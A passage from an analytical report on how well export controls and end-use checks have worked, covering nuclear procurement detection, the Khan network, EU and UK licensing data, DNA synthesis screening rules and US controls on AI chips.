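Reconstructing a known network can make a method look better than it is. *Sandia computer simulation monitors traffic in contraband nuclear material* (2007) describes a program by David York of Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory. York looked for clusters in reports of thefts, seizures and destinations of nuclear and radiological material. He said that the data let him "retrospectively depict" the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who supplied centrifuge technology to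 other countries. By then York knew what he was looking for. Judging whether the program could have exposed Khan in time would require knowing how many false leads it would also have produced.

### The C4ADS pilot

A two-year pilot project produced more concrete results. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe how NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that analyses security data, searched commercially available shipping records for companies buying on behalf of nuclear programs. The records named the sender and recipient of each shipment. Screening them by product category did little to find new suspects, because the categories were too broad to isolate nuclear-related goods. The team therefore looked at trading relationships, using Pakistan as its main published example:

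1. Analysts began with 55 companies and organisations in Pakistan that the American or Japanese government had identified as buying for its nuclear program.
2. They found the foreign suppliers that had traded with these buyers.
3. They looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same suppliers, and found 3,080.

Sharing a supplier with a suspect company is weak evidence by itself, since a popular manufacturer may have thousands of honest customers. The analysts used further network analysis and investigation to assess the risk from each company. During the research, the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List at least six companies that C4ADS had rated particularly high risk.

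These six listings are encouraging, but they do not give a success rate. Most of the 3,080 companies were never firmly accused, so dividing six by 3,080 would understate the method's accuracy. A company's absence from the Entity List also does not show that it is innocent, since the department may lack evidence or have reasons to wait.

The team also used machine learning to find shipments by companies that were already on official lists. Shipping records spell and abbreviate the same company's name in many ways, so the model also used other details, such as the address, the goods and the trading partners. It roughly doubled the number of shipments that the team could attribute to listed companies.

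In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, the model flagged 46. Analysts checked these in about an hour and found two false alarms, so about 96% of the flags were correct. That is far better than the 8% in the worked example, but the task was easier because the analysts wanted to know whether a shipment belonged to a listed company, not whether the goods were for a weapon. They then investigated a ship that had carried several of the flagged shipments and circulated their findings within two days of the goods' arrival, which was too late to stop those goods from reaching the country.

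To find unlisted companies, the engineers used an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained it on all shipments except those by companies with reported links to the country's weapons program. The model learned to reconstruct ordinary trade accurately and made larger errors on unfamiliar shipments, which analysts then examined. From 4.3 million rows of data it produced 50 leads. The Commerce Department listed at least four of the companies during the project, or at least 8% of the leads if each was a separate company. The engineers did not establish how many illicit shipments the model missed because they looked ordinary.

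One lead was a company about half an hour from a research laboratory and enrichment plant. It had no online presence and did not appear in corporate registries, but it had imported a range of industrial equipment. The analysts' manual search had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known suspects. The Commerce Department later took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers. The shipping records did not describe the goods precisely enough to show whether any were on a control list, so the company remained only a suspect.

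The pilot falls between reconstructing a program afterward and detecting it in advance. It identified some companies before the American government listed them, but only from shipments that had already taken place, so it could help prevent later sales but not the ones it found. The results do not support Arterburn and colleagues' suggestion that evading detection may one day become impossible. The team had not yet tested the autoencoder on regularly updated data or studied how buyers might respond, and they acknowledge that governments could restrict access to the shipping records.

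### Enquiries that never became sales

Shipping records cover only completed sales, so the orders that the vacuum manufacturer turned away in 2006 would not appear in the data that C4ADS used. The IAEA began collecting such refused enquiries after Libya's secret nuclear weapons program came to light in December 2003. Tarvainen, who headed the agency's trade analysis unit, writes in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that it was set up in November 2004. From 2006 the IAEA asked governments to share information about suspicious purchasing. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 governments, and several were passing on export denials and enquiries that companies had not filled.

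The idea is that a secret program still has to buy sensitive items on the open market, and its attempts leave traces even when they fail. A company's export control office can link enquiries received by its own sales offices, but the IAEA can link enquiries received by competing companies in different countries and compare them with what a government has declared. Marinova (2014), in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*, describes how analysts combined the enquiries with trade statistics and surveys of each country's manufacturers. If a country seeks specialised equipment but has declared no nuclear work that needs it and has no other industry that uses it, the analysts have a reason to ask questions.

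Asking questions is a sensible response when most flags are likely to be false alarms. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes an analyst comparing a country's declarations with trade records, including the quantities, dates, suppliers and recipients. If something does not match, the agency can ask the government for an explanation or send inspectors. An innocent country may lose some time but keeps the goods.

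The main weakness is that governments take part voluntarily. The IAEA's secretariat once proposed that its board ask all member states to share such information, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on any specific recommendations. In 2009 the agency did not regularly receive the Nuclear Suppliers Group's denial notices either. A program could escape detection by buying from countries that did not report, much as Iraq moved its buying to countries without controls. The agency also planned to track the outreach program's returns by the average volume of data from each company visit, which would not show whether the data helped to find anything.

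Tarvainen gives no example of a secret program that the outreach had uncovered. He does report that the IAEA had detected weak signs of undeclared activity in Libya before December 2003, but did not clearly understand whether they were important.

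## 2003 to 2026: how well the controls worked

Libya had already received centrifuges and a weapon design from abroad when it gave up its secret nuclear program in December 2003. Whether export controls failed there depends on what they were meant to achieve.

A control may prevent a program from getting something essential, or only delay it while the buyer looks for another supplier or learns to make the item. It may also raise the program's costs, because secret buying requires front companies and middlemen who charge for the risk. The attempt to buy may also expose the program to someone who can act. These aims sometimes conflict. A government that refuses an order at once keeps the item out of the program but warns the buyer. If it lets the buyer carry on, it may learn who else is involved, but it may also lose track of the goods.

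Prevention, delay and cost are all hard to measure. Even the UN inspectors, with all their records on Iraq, did not quantify the delay there. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes the same difficulty with American controls on the Soviet Union. The CIA struggled to measure the effect of those controls, but doubted that they worked, because the United States often failed to get other suppliers to cooperate and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc.

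Governments do count denials, but the count measures none of these things well. Suppose one government refuses 500 orders in a year, and the buyers replace all of them within a month from other countries. Another government refuses five, including one for a machine that nobody else makes. The first government has a hundred times as many denials but has probably achieved less. A falling count is also hard to interpret, because buyers may have given up or may have found a supplier who doesn't ask for a licence.

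### What the licensing figures count

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use exports in 2024, and 487 denials. The denials equal about 0.4% of that total, most of which involved no individual decision. The total includes 89,388 uses of EU general authorisations, which are standing permissions for whole classes of exports. Almost all of these uses covered trade with ten friendly countries, such as Japan and the United States. If most of the denials concerned individual applications, it is better to compare them with the 18,549 individual licences, which gives about one denial for every 38 licences.

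The same report puts the value of individual authorisations for "other/non-listed" items at EUR 3.2 billion, about 9% of the total. This is the closest EU figure to a measure of catch-all activity, but it combines unlisted goods with an undefined "other" group and covers only exports that governments approved. Denials for all goods totalled only EUR 0.2 billion. Even if every denied export had been unlisted, governments would have approved roughly sixteen times as much in this category by value as they refused. That could mean that the clauses mostly applied to exports to honest customers, which officials then cleared, or that officials were too ready to accept a stated end use.

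The Commission's report has no separate count of denials under the catch-all clauses. The member states' underlying data are in an accompanying staff document.

British figures are more useful, because the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists catch-all refusals separately. One catch-all clause covers weapons of mass destruction, and the other, which Britain widened in 2022, covers unlisted goods for military use in certain destinations.

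| Ground for refusing unlisted goods | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 77 | 33 | 34 |
| Military end use | 447 | 296 | 194 |

Britain refused 508 applications for standard individual licences in 2025, 3.6% of those it decided. Officials recorded at most 228 of these refusals under the two catch-all clauses, an upper limit because one refusal can rest on several grounds. The true catch-all total may be a little higher, because officials record refusals under an older part of the military clause as embargo cases. The clauses are in regular use, but calculating their success rate would also require knowing how many suspect orders nobody reported.

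Border officers stopped unlisted goods from leaving Britain in another 77 cases in 2025 because of a risk that the goods would go to a military or weapons program. The exporters had presumably noticed nothing, or had noticed something and gone ahead, so the authority's power to intervene was the last safeguard.

Penalties for breaching export controls vary widely. In 2022, a court fined a company £660 plus costs for exporting a controlled chemical to Pakistan. In 2025, four British exporters paid settlements totalling about £4.3 million for unlicensed exports, and British courts convicted nobody of a strategic export offence.

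### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its customers no longer had to find hundreds of parts on the open market, because Khan's associates bought parts for them and had workshops in several countries make components.

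One workshop was in Malaysia. Its managers told investigators they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Western intelligence agencies had been following the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying the parts to Libya diverted to Italy, where officials removed the cargo. No list or exporter's report led to this seizure. Malaysia did not pass a general law on dual-use exports until 2010, so a suspicious manager would have had no licensing office to go to.

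Intelligence exposed the network, and Libya abandoned its program soon afterwards. By then the network had been trading for well over a decade, and Iran had already received the designs on which it based its enrichment program.

Some of the network's suppliers worked in countries with well-developed controls. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, admitted in a plea bargain that he had illegally exported vacuum technology for uranium enrichment between 1999 and 2003. German law hadn't prevented the exports, but it allowed a court to sentence him to five and a half years in prison.

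The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a different kind of failure. From 1999 to 2004 the Munich company Vacom shipped pumps and other equipment to Pakistan. German officials reviewed the goods, but the company's owner obtained authorisation by giving them false information. A court later sentenced him to more than seven years in prison for sales worth about €400,000.

### Aluminium tubes for North Korea

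In April 2003 the German government intercepted 214 aluminium tubes, weighing 22 tonnes, that a small company, Optronic, was trying to export. According to a *Der Spiegel* report carried by SpaceWar, the buyer was Nam Chon Gang, a North Korean company. OODA Loop (2003) adds that the tubes came from Britain and were to travel through China. Prosecutors said the tubes were for North Korea's nuclear program. If so, the interception kept at least this shipment from reaching it.

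The charges don't establish that a catch-all clause worked in this case, though people sometimes cite it as a success for such clauses. The main suspect's alleged offence was failing to obtain a permit, which could have been required by either a control list or a catch-all notice. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that by the time the trial began, he also faced charges of breaking weapons embargoes and assisting the North Korean program. Crediting a catch-all notice would require evidence that the authorities had told the company about the end use before it shipped the goods. It is also unclear from the charges who first raised concerns.

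The case more clearly shows the limits of naming end users. The UN Security Council did not add Nam Chon Gang to its sanctions list until July 2009, six years after the interception, so an exporter who checked the list before then would not have found the name there.

### Iran's purchases

A UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran from 2010 to 2015 described Iranian attempts to buy unlisted goods and goods just below a threshold on a control list. Many list entries cover only products above a certain level of performance, so that ordinary versions stay free of controls. A program can therefore do without the listed version if a slightly worse one is good enough.

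Catch-all clauses cover both kinds of goods, which is a strong reason for having them. But the panel relied largely on reports from governments, which can report only the attempts they notice. Its cases are therefore better evidence of what Iran sought than of how much it obtained.

At least one timely warning did not stop the goods. JTA's *German men sentenced for smuggling nuclear components to Iran* (2013) reports that four men had procured parts for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak while claiming to send them to Turkey and Azerbaijan. American intelligence had reportedly told German export authorities about the planned shipments in 2009, but the shipments went ahead. Critics called for consequences at the German licensing office. The warning may have been too vague to act on, since officials need to know which company is shipping what. If it was specific, the office failed to use a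 power it already had.

The controls worked better in a case involving listed goods. King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* (2014) reports that between 2007 and 2012, buyers thought to be under Iranian control sought large quantities of a controlled aluminium tube. The United States refused a licence for a shipment to Malaysia. A man in Europe then allegedly agreed to help get round the refusal. Officials replaced the tubes with harmless goods, let the shipment proceed, and arrested him.

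The list stopped the first shipment. It also gave officials an application that identified the goods and the route, which probably made the second attempt easier to recognise. A catch-all clause can give officials the same power to refuse, but it doesn't create the same routine record of who is asking for what.

### Could controls stop a state from building centrifuges?

David Albright and R. Scott Kemp draw different conclusions from the history of centrifuge programs. Albright and colleagues found that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years depended on foreign supplies in important ways. They expected developing countries to keep needing them, and thought governments could stop future illicit trade if they had the political will.

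Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He relies on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on previously secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he adds that he interviewed technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources." The basic design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved greatly since then.

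Much of the evidence on each side is compatible with the other's view, because Albright's evidence shows what states did and Kemp's shows what they could have done. A state may buy a part abroad because that is quicker, even if its own engineers could make it. A state that could in principle make a centrifuge may also lack the patience or money to do so.

The main disagreement is about how much a refusal delays a program. If a state could build a working enrichment plant in five years with imported parts and in eight years without them, perfect controls would delay it by three years and leaky controls by less. Kemp's argument implies that this delay has become short for a basic centrifuge. Albright can reply that states kept importing parts at considerable expense and risk, so they must have valued the time saved. That is a good argument, though some programs may import out of habit or because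 their managers are under pressure to show progress.

Albright and colleagues want companies and governments to share suspicious enquiries, because foreign purchases can reveal a secret program. But Kemp points out that a secret centrifuge program is extremely hard to detect, and that one that imports nothing leaves no enquiries to share. He argues that strict controls could even push a capable state towards building without imports, which outsiders are least likely to notice.

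Libya fits both accounts. It bought centrifuges instead of developing its own, and its purchases helped to expose it. Kemp attributes Libya's failure to weak institutions and says that Iraq may have had the same problem. He concedes that controls on technology can make matters worse for such a program. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea don't settle the question, because all three worked from Urenco technology, and the best test of Kemp's claim would be a program that started from nothing.

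Counting enrichment plants doesn't settle how well export controls worked either. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, estimates that about 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components found in nuclear facilities, but lists only 14 that operate enrichment plants. Most of the other 96 probably did not want a plant, so the gap is not strong evidence that the controls worked. Kemp attributes the restraint of many capable states to their alliances, their trade and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons.

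Acton still thinks trade controls matter, because an independent enrichment program would probably cost at least a few hundred million dollars. A determined government can raise that much, but many smaller organisations could not. Together with Kemp's concession about weak institutions, this suggests that controls work best against buyers who are short of money, skill or organisation, and worst against a competent state.

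The policy gap is narrower than Kemp's title suggests. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes his proposal as a rebalancing, in which governments would rely less on restricting supply and do more to influence why states want the bomb. Someone could accept that and still want a licensing office to refuse a license for Iran's tubes. But if Kemp is right, a refusal delays a weapons program less than officials may suppose, and governments need to use that delay for diplomacy.

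Kemp's argument concerns one technology, so it doesn't show that controls are equally weak for pathogens, chemicals or missiles. But it matters for experiment review, because he thinks the remaining barrier is knowing how to run a research and development program. An AI system that plans a sequence of experiments, interprets the results and chooses the next step supplies some of that know-how. If such systems become good enough, they could help the poorly organised programs that controls have worked best against.

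### Ordinary electronics for Russia

The nuclear cases involved fairly specialised goods and few buyers. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the controls on a much larger trade. In response, a coalition that the European Commission counts at 39 members adopted substantially similar export controls. Ordinary electronics still reached Russia through companies in other countries, and Western parts continued to appear in Russian weapons.

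AP's *A German court convicts a businessman of delivering components* reports that between January 2020 and May 2023 a man delivered more than 120,000 electronic components to Russian companies associated with making military equipment such as drones. The court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison and confiscated about €880,000, an amount matching the proceeds of his sales, which averaged about €7 per component.

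Catch-all clauses are difficult to apply to such goods. The same part may go into a washing machine or a drone, so the item is little guide to its end use. Manufacturers often sell through several distributors and may never hear of the final buyer, in which case they have no knowledge or suspicion that would trigger the clause. Officials can notify a manufacturer about a particular customer, but a new trading company can place the next order. An office could investigate every order for a rare machine tool, but the profit on a box of cheap components might not cover the cost of investigating.

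Governments responded by returning to lists. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list of high-priority goods for Russia's war effort, which had 50 entries by 2024. It identifies goods by customs code, so a customs officer or a bank can look for them without first judging anyone's intentions. In 2024 the EU adopted three packages of sanctions that extended its restrictions on advanced technology, partly in response to what had been found on the battlefield, and named companies both inside and outside Russia.

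Unlike the early nuclear lists, the priority list consists largely of goods with a huge civilian market. It helps authorities enforce the ban on sales to Russia. When the buyer is in a third country, exporters and officials use the list mainly to identify orders that deserve questions about the end user, and they use end-use analysis to deal with the doubtful ones. Kurland, testifying about American end-use checks in 2023, said the overwhelming majority aimed to counter Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries or to monitor exports to China.

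Lists still have weaknesses. If officials add a component after finding it in a missile, Russia has already obtained some. Customs codes are broad, so they cover many legitimate sales, and a buyer may switch to a substitute under another code. But the alternative is to rely on exporters to notice suspicious sales, and judging by trade since 2022, too few of them do. A catch-all clause remains useful for goods the list has missed and for customers about whom officials have specific information. It can't be the main control when suspect orders are numerous, low-priced and nearly identical to legitimate ones.

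British licensing figures give some idea of how much work end-use review creates for officials. The number of applications stayed fairly steady, but the licensing office reports that more of them became complex, partly because of Russia and conflict in the Middle East. In 2025 it decided only about half of its standard applications within 20 working days, against a target of 70%. A difficult move to a new computer system also contributed to the delays. The office now assesses some similar complex applications in batches, and one of its advisory teams is testing an automated tool to sort cases. A laboratory that receives thousands of AI-proposed experiments would probably need to sort them too, though similar applications do not necessarily belong to the same program.

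### Different rules inside the EU

The EU's figures combine the decisions of 27 countries that don't all apply the same clauses. Eleven member states, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, don't have the suspicion test for unlisted goods. In several of the EU's largest exporting countries, controls on these goods therefore still depend on the exporter's awareness or on notice from the authorities.

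The Official Journal of the European Union shows similar divisions over two other options:

| Optional extension | Adopted | Adopted in part | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion test for unlisted dual-use goods | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| Suspicion test for unlisted cyber-surveillance goods | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| Wider controls on brokers | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The brokering option matters for trade through third countries, because a broker can arrange a sale between two foreign companies without the goods entering the EU. The Netherlands has wider brokering controls but no suspicion test, while Denmark has the suspicion test but not the wider brokering controls. Six countries, including Ireland, Italy and Sweden, have adopted all three options in full, and seven, including Germany and France, have adopted none.

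It is hard to tell how much these differences matter in practice. Germany appears repeatedly in the smuggling cases, but it makes a lot of the equipment that weapons programs want, and its prosecutors have pursued those who supply it. A suspicion test would have made little difference to Lerch or the owner of Vacom, who were already breaking the law. It could matter for an honest exporter with a serious doubt, but if that exporter ships the goods lawfully and never learns where they went, there may be no case to count.

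## 2010 to 2026: end-use checks reach gene synthesis and AI computing

Since 2010, governments and suppliers have extended end-use checks to gene synthesis and cloud computing, partly by borrowing from export control. Export law applies to sales across a border, but a company that makes DNA to order may sell to a laboratory in the next town, and a cloud-computing company sells the use of machines that never move. Both are supporting research that the customer has not yet done.

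### Checking the sequence and the customer

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a gene synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from live virus. Controls on shipping pathogens are less effective if a buyer can order the genetic material instead. The US health department (HHS, 2023) later cited the misuse of synthetic DNA to bypass existing controls as a reason for its guidance to suppliers.

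*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how companies developed their checks. In 2009 five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to screen both sequences and customers. Software compares each order with databases of known genes and regulated pathogens. If it finds a worrying match, a human expert accepts the order, rejects it, or accepts it subject to further checks on the customer. Companies also compare customers' names with government lists and ask about the intended use when someone orders a controlled sequence.

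Suppose a gene synthesis company receives an order that closely matches a gene from a regulated animal virus. The company asks who will use the DNA and why. If the customer says she is developing a vaccine, her published work supports this, and her university's biosafety office confirms the project, the company can reasonably fill the order. If the same order came from someone in the university's accounts department, the stated use would not fit their job, and the company should refuse unless it got a very good explanation.

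A red flag about the customer can also prompt questions when the sequence looks harmless. In its 2010 guidance, HHS advised companies to follow up every red flag that might indicate an inappropriate end use, end user or destination. This part of the check resembles a catch-all clause because it can stop an order for an unlisted sequence. But a customer who orders such a sequence and raises no red flag generally does not have to explain its purpose.

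The resemblance to export control is partly deliberate. *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020), a set of slides that names no author or agency, states that industry groups in "emerging chem/bio fields" adopted end-use and end-user screening modelled on the Australia Group's guidelines and lists. The slides do not mention gene synthesis, but the description fits. According to Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC's pathogen database includes the Australia Group's list. This is good evidence that the companies borrowed the list, but weaker evidence that they also borrowed their questions about purpose from the group.

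Expert review of DNA orders is expensive. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. The financial pressure remained, because the price of DNA kept falling while each doubtful order still took an expert's time. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents said screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA.

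### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The 2010 guidance was voluntary, even for federally funded laboratories. HHS asked companies to screen orders for sequences from pathogens and toxins already regulated within the United States and, for foreign orders, those on the main US dual-use export list. It declined to add other sequences, partly because nobody had objective criteria for deciding which ones were dangerous. HHS asked companies to contact the FBI if they could not resolve a concern.

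In 2023 HHS widened the guidance to include sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they come from unregulated organisms. The revised guidance also addressed laboratories, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

The White House science office then turned the advice into a funding condition. Under its 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance. Suppliers included cloud laboratories and contract research organisations, so the framework could have applied to the kind of laboratory that ran GPT-5's protein experiments.

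On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice of the coming change, but the replacement was late. The old framework's stricter requirements were due to begin on 13 October 2026 and would have required suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

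The White House published the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen orders above a minimum length with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A benchtop synthesiser must not run any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

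The new policy has penalties that the voluntary guidance lacked. A violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal funding for up to five years, and it can count against the researcher's whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on an article in *Science*, says some biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but doubted its reach. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. The policy also does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to close that gap by combining two bills so that every supplier to the American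 market must screen.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, similar to the voluntary American guidance of 2023. Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, for sequences from some regulated organisms, ask for proof of legal authorisation. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that these would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the rules in 2027.

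### Orders divided over time or between suppliers

A customer could divide a dangerous sequence into several orders that each look harmless. Governments were slow to address this. The guidance HHS issued in 2010 dealt with a different problem, a dangerous sequence embedded in a longer harmless one, which is like a controlled pump inside an uncontrolled machine. By 2020, commenters on the guidance were asking that companies assess each order together with the customer's other orders.

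| Rules | Legal force | Treatment of split orders |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Voluntary | Covers a sequence hidden within one order |
| US guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | Suppliers should consider whether pieces from several orders could fit together |
| US framework, 2024 | Condition of federal funding | From October 2026, suppliers were to use methods that detect such pieces in bulk or multiple orders |
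| NSTM-6, 2026 | Condition of federal funding, with penalties | No specific duty in NTI's summary |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Suppliers should consult their customer records for repeat orders |
| EU proposal, 2025 | Binding if adopted | No specific duty in Mehta and Hopkins' summary |

The 2024 framework had the clearest provision on split orders, but the White House replaced the framework about three weeks after that provision was due to take effect. NIST may still cover split orders in the screening standards it is writing for NSTM-6. Kevin Esvelt of MIT remains concerned that someone could divide a dangerous sequence between suppliers.

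Even a good rule about multiple orders would do little here if each supplier could check only its own records. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. None of the rules in the table appears to create one. The reporting duty in NSTM-6 comes closest, because verified screening tools will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An investigator could then connect reports from two suppliers, but would receive none if the customer divided the sequence so that neither supplier's tool flagged anything.

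A screening service that works for several suppliers might be able to compare their orders. However, customers often regard their sequences as trade secrets, and some services are designed to keep them secret. SecureDNA, a system that began at MIT, encrypts both the orders and its database of hazards, so it can find a dangerous match without exposing the customer's design. Checking an encrypted order against that database is a different task from comparing orders with each other. In 2010, HHS rejected a shared list of approved customers, partly because companies would have had to reveal who their customers were.

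Purchases spread across several companies can be harder to detect when the suppliers are in different countries. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%. Some large Chinese companies belong to the IGSC and have declared that they screen orders. The consortium's common protocol makes it harder for a customer to find a lax member, but it does not in itself let one member see what a customer has ordered from another. Suppliers often need to share information about suspicious orders to detect split purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent this.

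### How many suppliers comply

The evidence on compliance is thin. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that voluntary compliance with the American guidance was widespread. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. Neither finding measures how often suppliers catch dangerous orders, and a company can follow the protocol and still miss some.

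Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets imply that they think current performance is lower.

NIST's planned tests of screening tools and suppliers could provide the missing measurements, but publishing detailed results would show a malicious buyer which companies to try. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave buyers uncertain about which suppliers are weak at screening. NIST could publish an overall pass rate and give each supplier its own results privately.

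Companies that pay experts to investigate orders have a reason to favour compulsory rules, which would remove their disadvantage against competitors that skip the work. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials also used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for compulsory screening and recordkeeping.

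### Chips that train AI models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, so these chips are already on its control list. On 13 May 2025, BIS explained when its catch-all rules might also apply. Those rules matter most when a sale would otherwise need no licence or the chips have already left the United States.

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns the training of AI models for organisations with headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The exporter or other party may need a licence if it knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS named three kinds of activity:

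- Exporting chips, for example to a foreign cloud company, while knowing that the company will use them for such training.
- Changing the end use or end user of chips that a company abroad already has.
- Providing support or services for the training as a "U.S. person", a term that covers both people and companies.

The second item addresses a weakness that Iraq exploited when it turned a civilian vaccine plant over to its biological weapons program. A data centre might buy chips for ordinary business and later use them to train a model for a foreign weapons laboratory. That change of use can require a licence even if the chips never move. But someone must know about the change, and the original exporter may no longer be in contact with the data centre.

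BIS applied its usual knowledge standard. It also warned that it may add foreign companies that train such models to its Entity List even if they have broken no rule, according to *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. This lets the government act against a company abroad without proving what the company knew.

On the same day, BIS published eleven red flags in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several also apply to other exports: the buyer has almost no online presence, shares an address with a listed party, or will not say where its parent company is based. Others are specific to chips, such as a customer that started buying advanced chips only after the controls began, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run the chips.

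None of the eleven red flags concerns what the AI model is designed to do. They help an exporter identify a false buyer or a diversion to China, but not a real technology company that is training a model for a weapons program. For such cases, BIS advises exporters to obtain an end-use certificate from the customer. Cloud companies should also attest that they do not provide advanced chips for training models on behalf of organisations based in China or the other countries of concern. BIS suggests that suppliers or independent auditors visit data centres to confirm what they declare about their facilities, but a visitor cannot determine a model's purpose by looking at the servers.

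Later changes have mainly concerned where chips are and who can access them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the regulations still did not directly control cloud access as of July 2026. A bill before Congress would give BIS the power to do so. Another, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. Also in 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included showing inspectors fake servers. A location check might catch such a substitution, but it would not show how the real servers were being used.

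### Declared uses and lines of business

Avellar and Grunewald's paper, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first published in August 2026 and which appeared again in September, proposes ten checks that could be in place within about a year. Two of them concern end use. The first asks whether the customer's declared use fits its line of business:

1. The customer tells the chip seller or cloud company what business it is in, what work it plans and where, and acknowledges the prohibited uses.
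2. An accredited auditor compares this declaration with company registers, annual reports and other public records.
3. The auditor sends BIS a standard form confirming that the two are consistent.

BIS would need to create a system for accrediting auditors, as none exists yet. To limit the burden, it could apply the check only to customers who use more than a set amount of computing. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory with unusually high use. Such use would justify questions, but many biologists now have legitimate uses for large AI models, so flagging it could produce many false alarms.

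The authors rate this check's effectiveness as "Low", their bottom grade, meaning that "a moderately resourced adversary acting alone" can defeat it. They expect it to fail against a sophisticated buyer who sets up or acquires a company with a plausible need for computing. They recommend it for customers in countries where diversion is less likely, or alongside other checks. They did not test the methods, so the grades reflect their judgment.

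Their second proposal measures how much computing a customer uses. A cloud company would estimate the number of arithmetic operations from its records:

*operations = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips*

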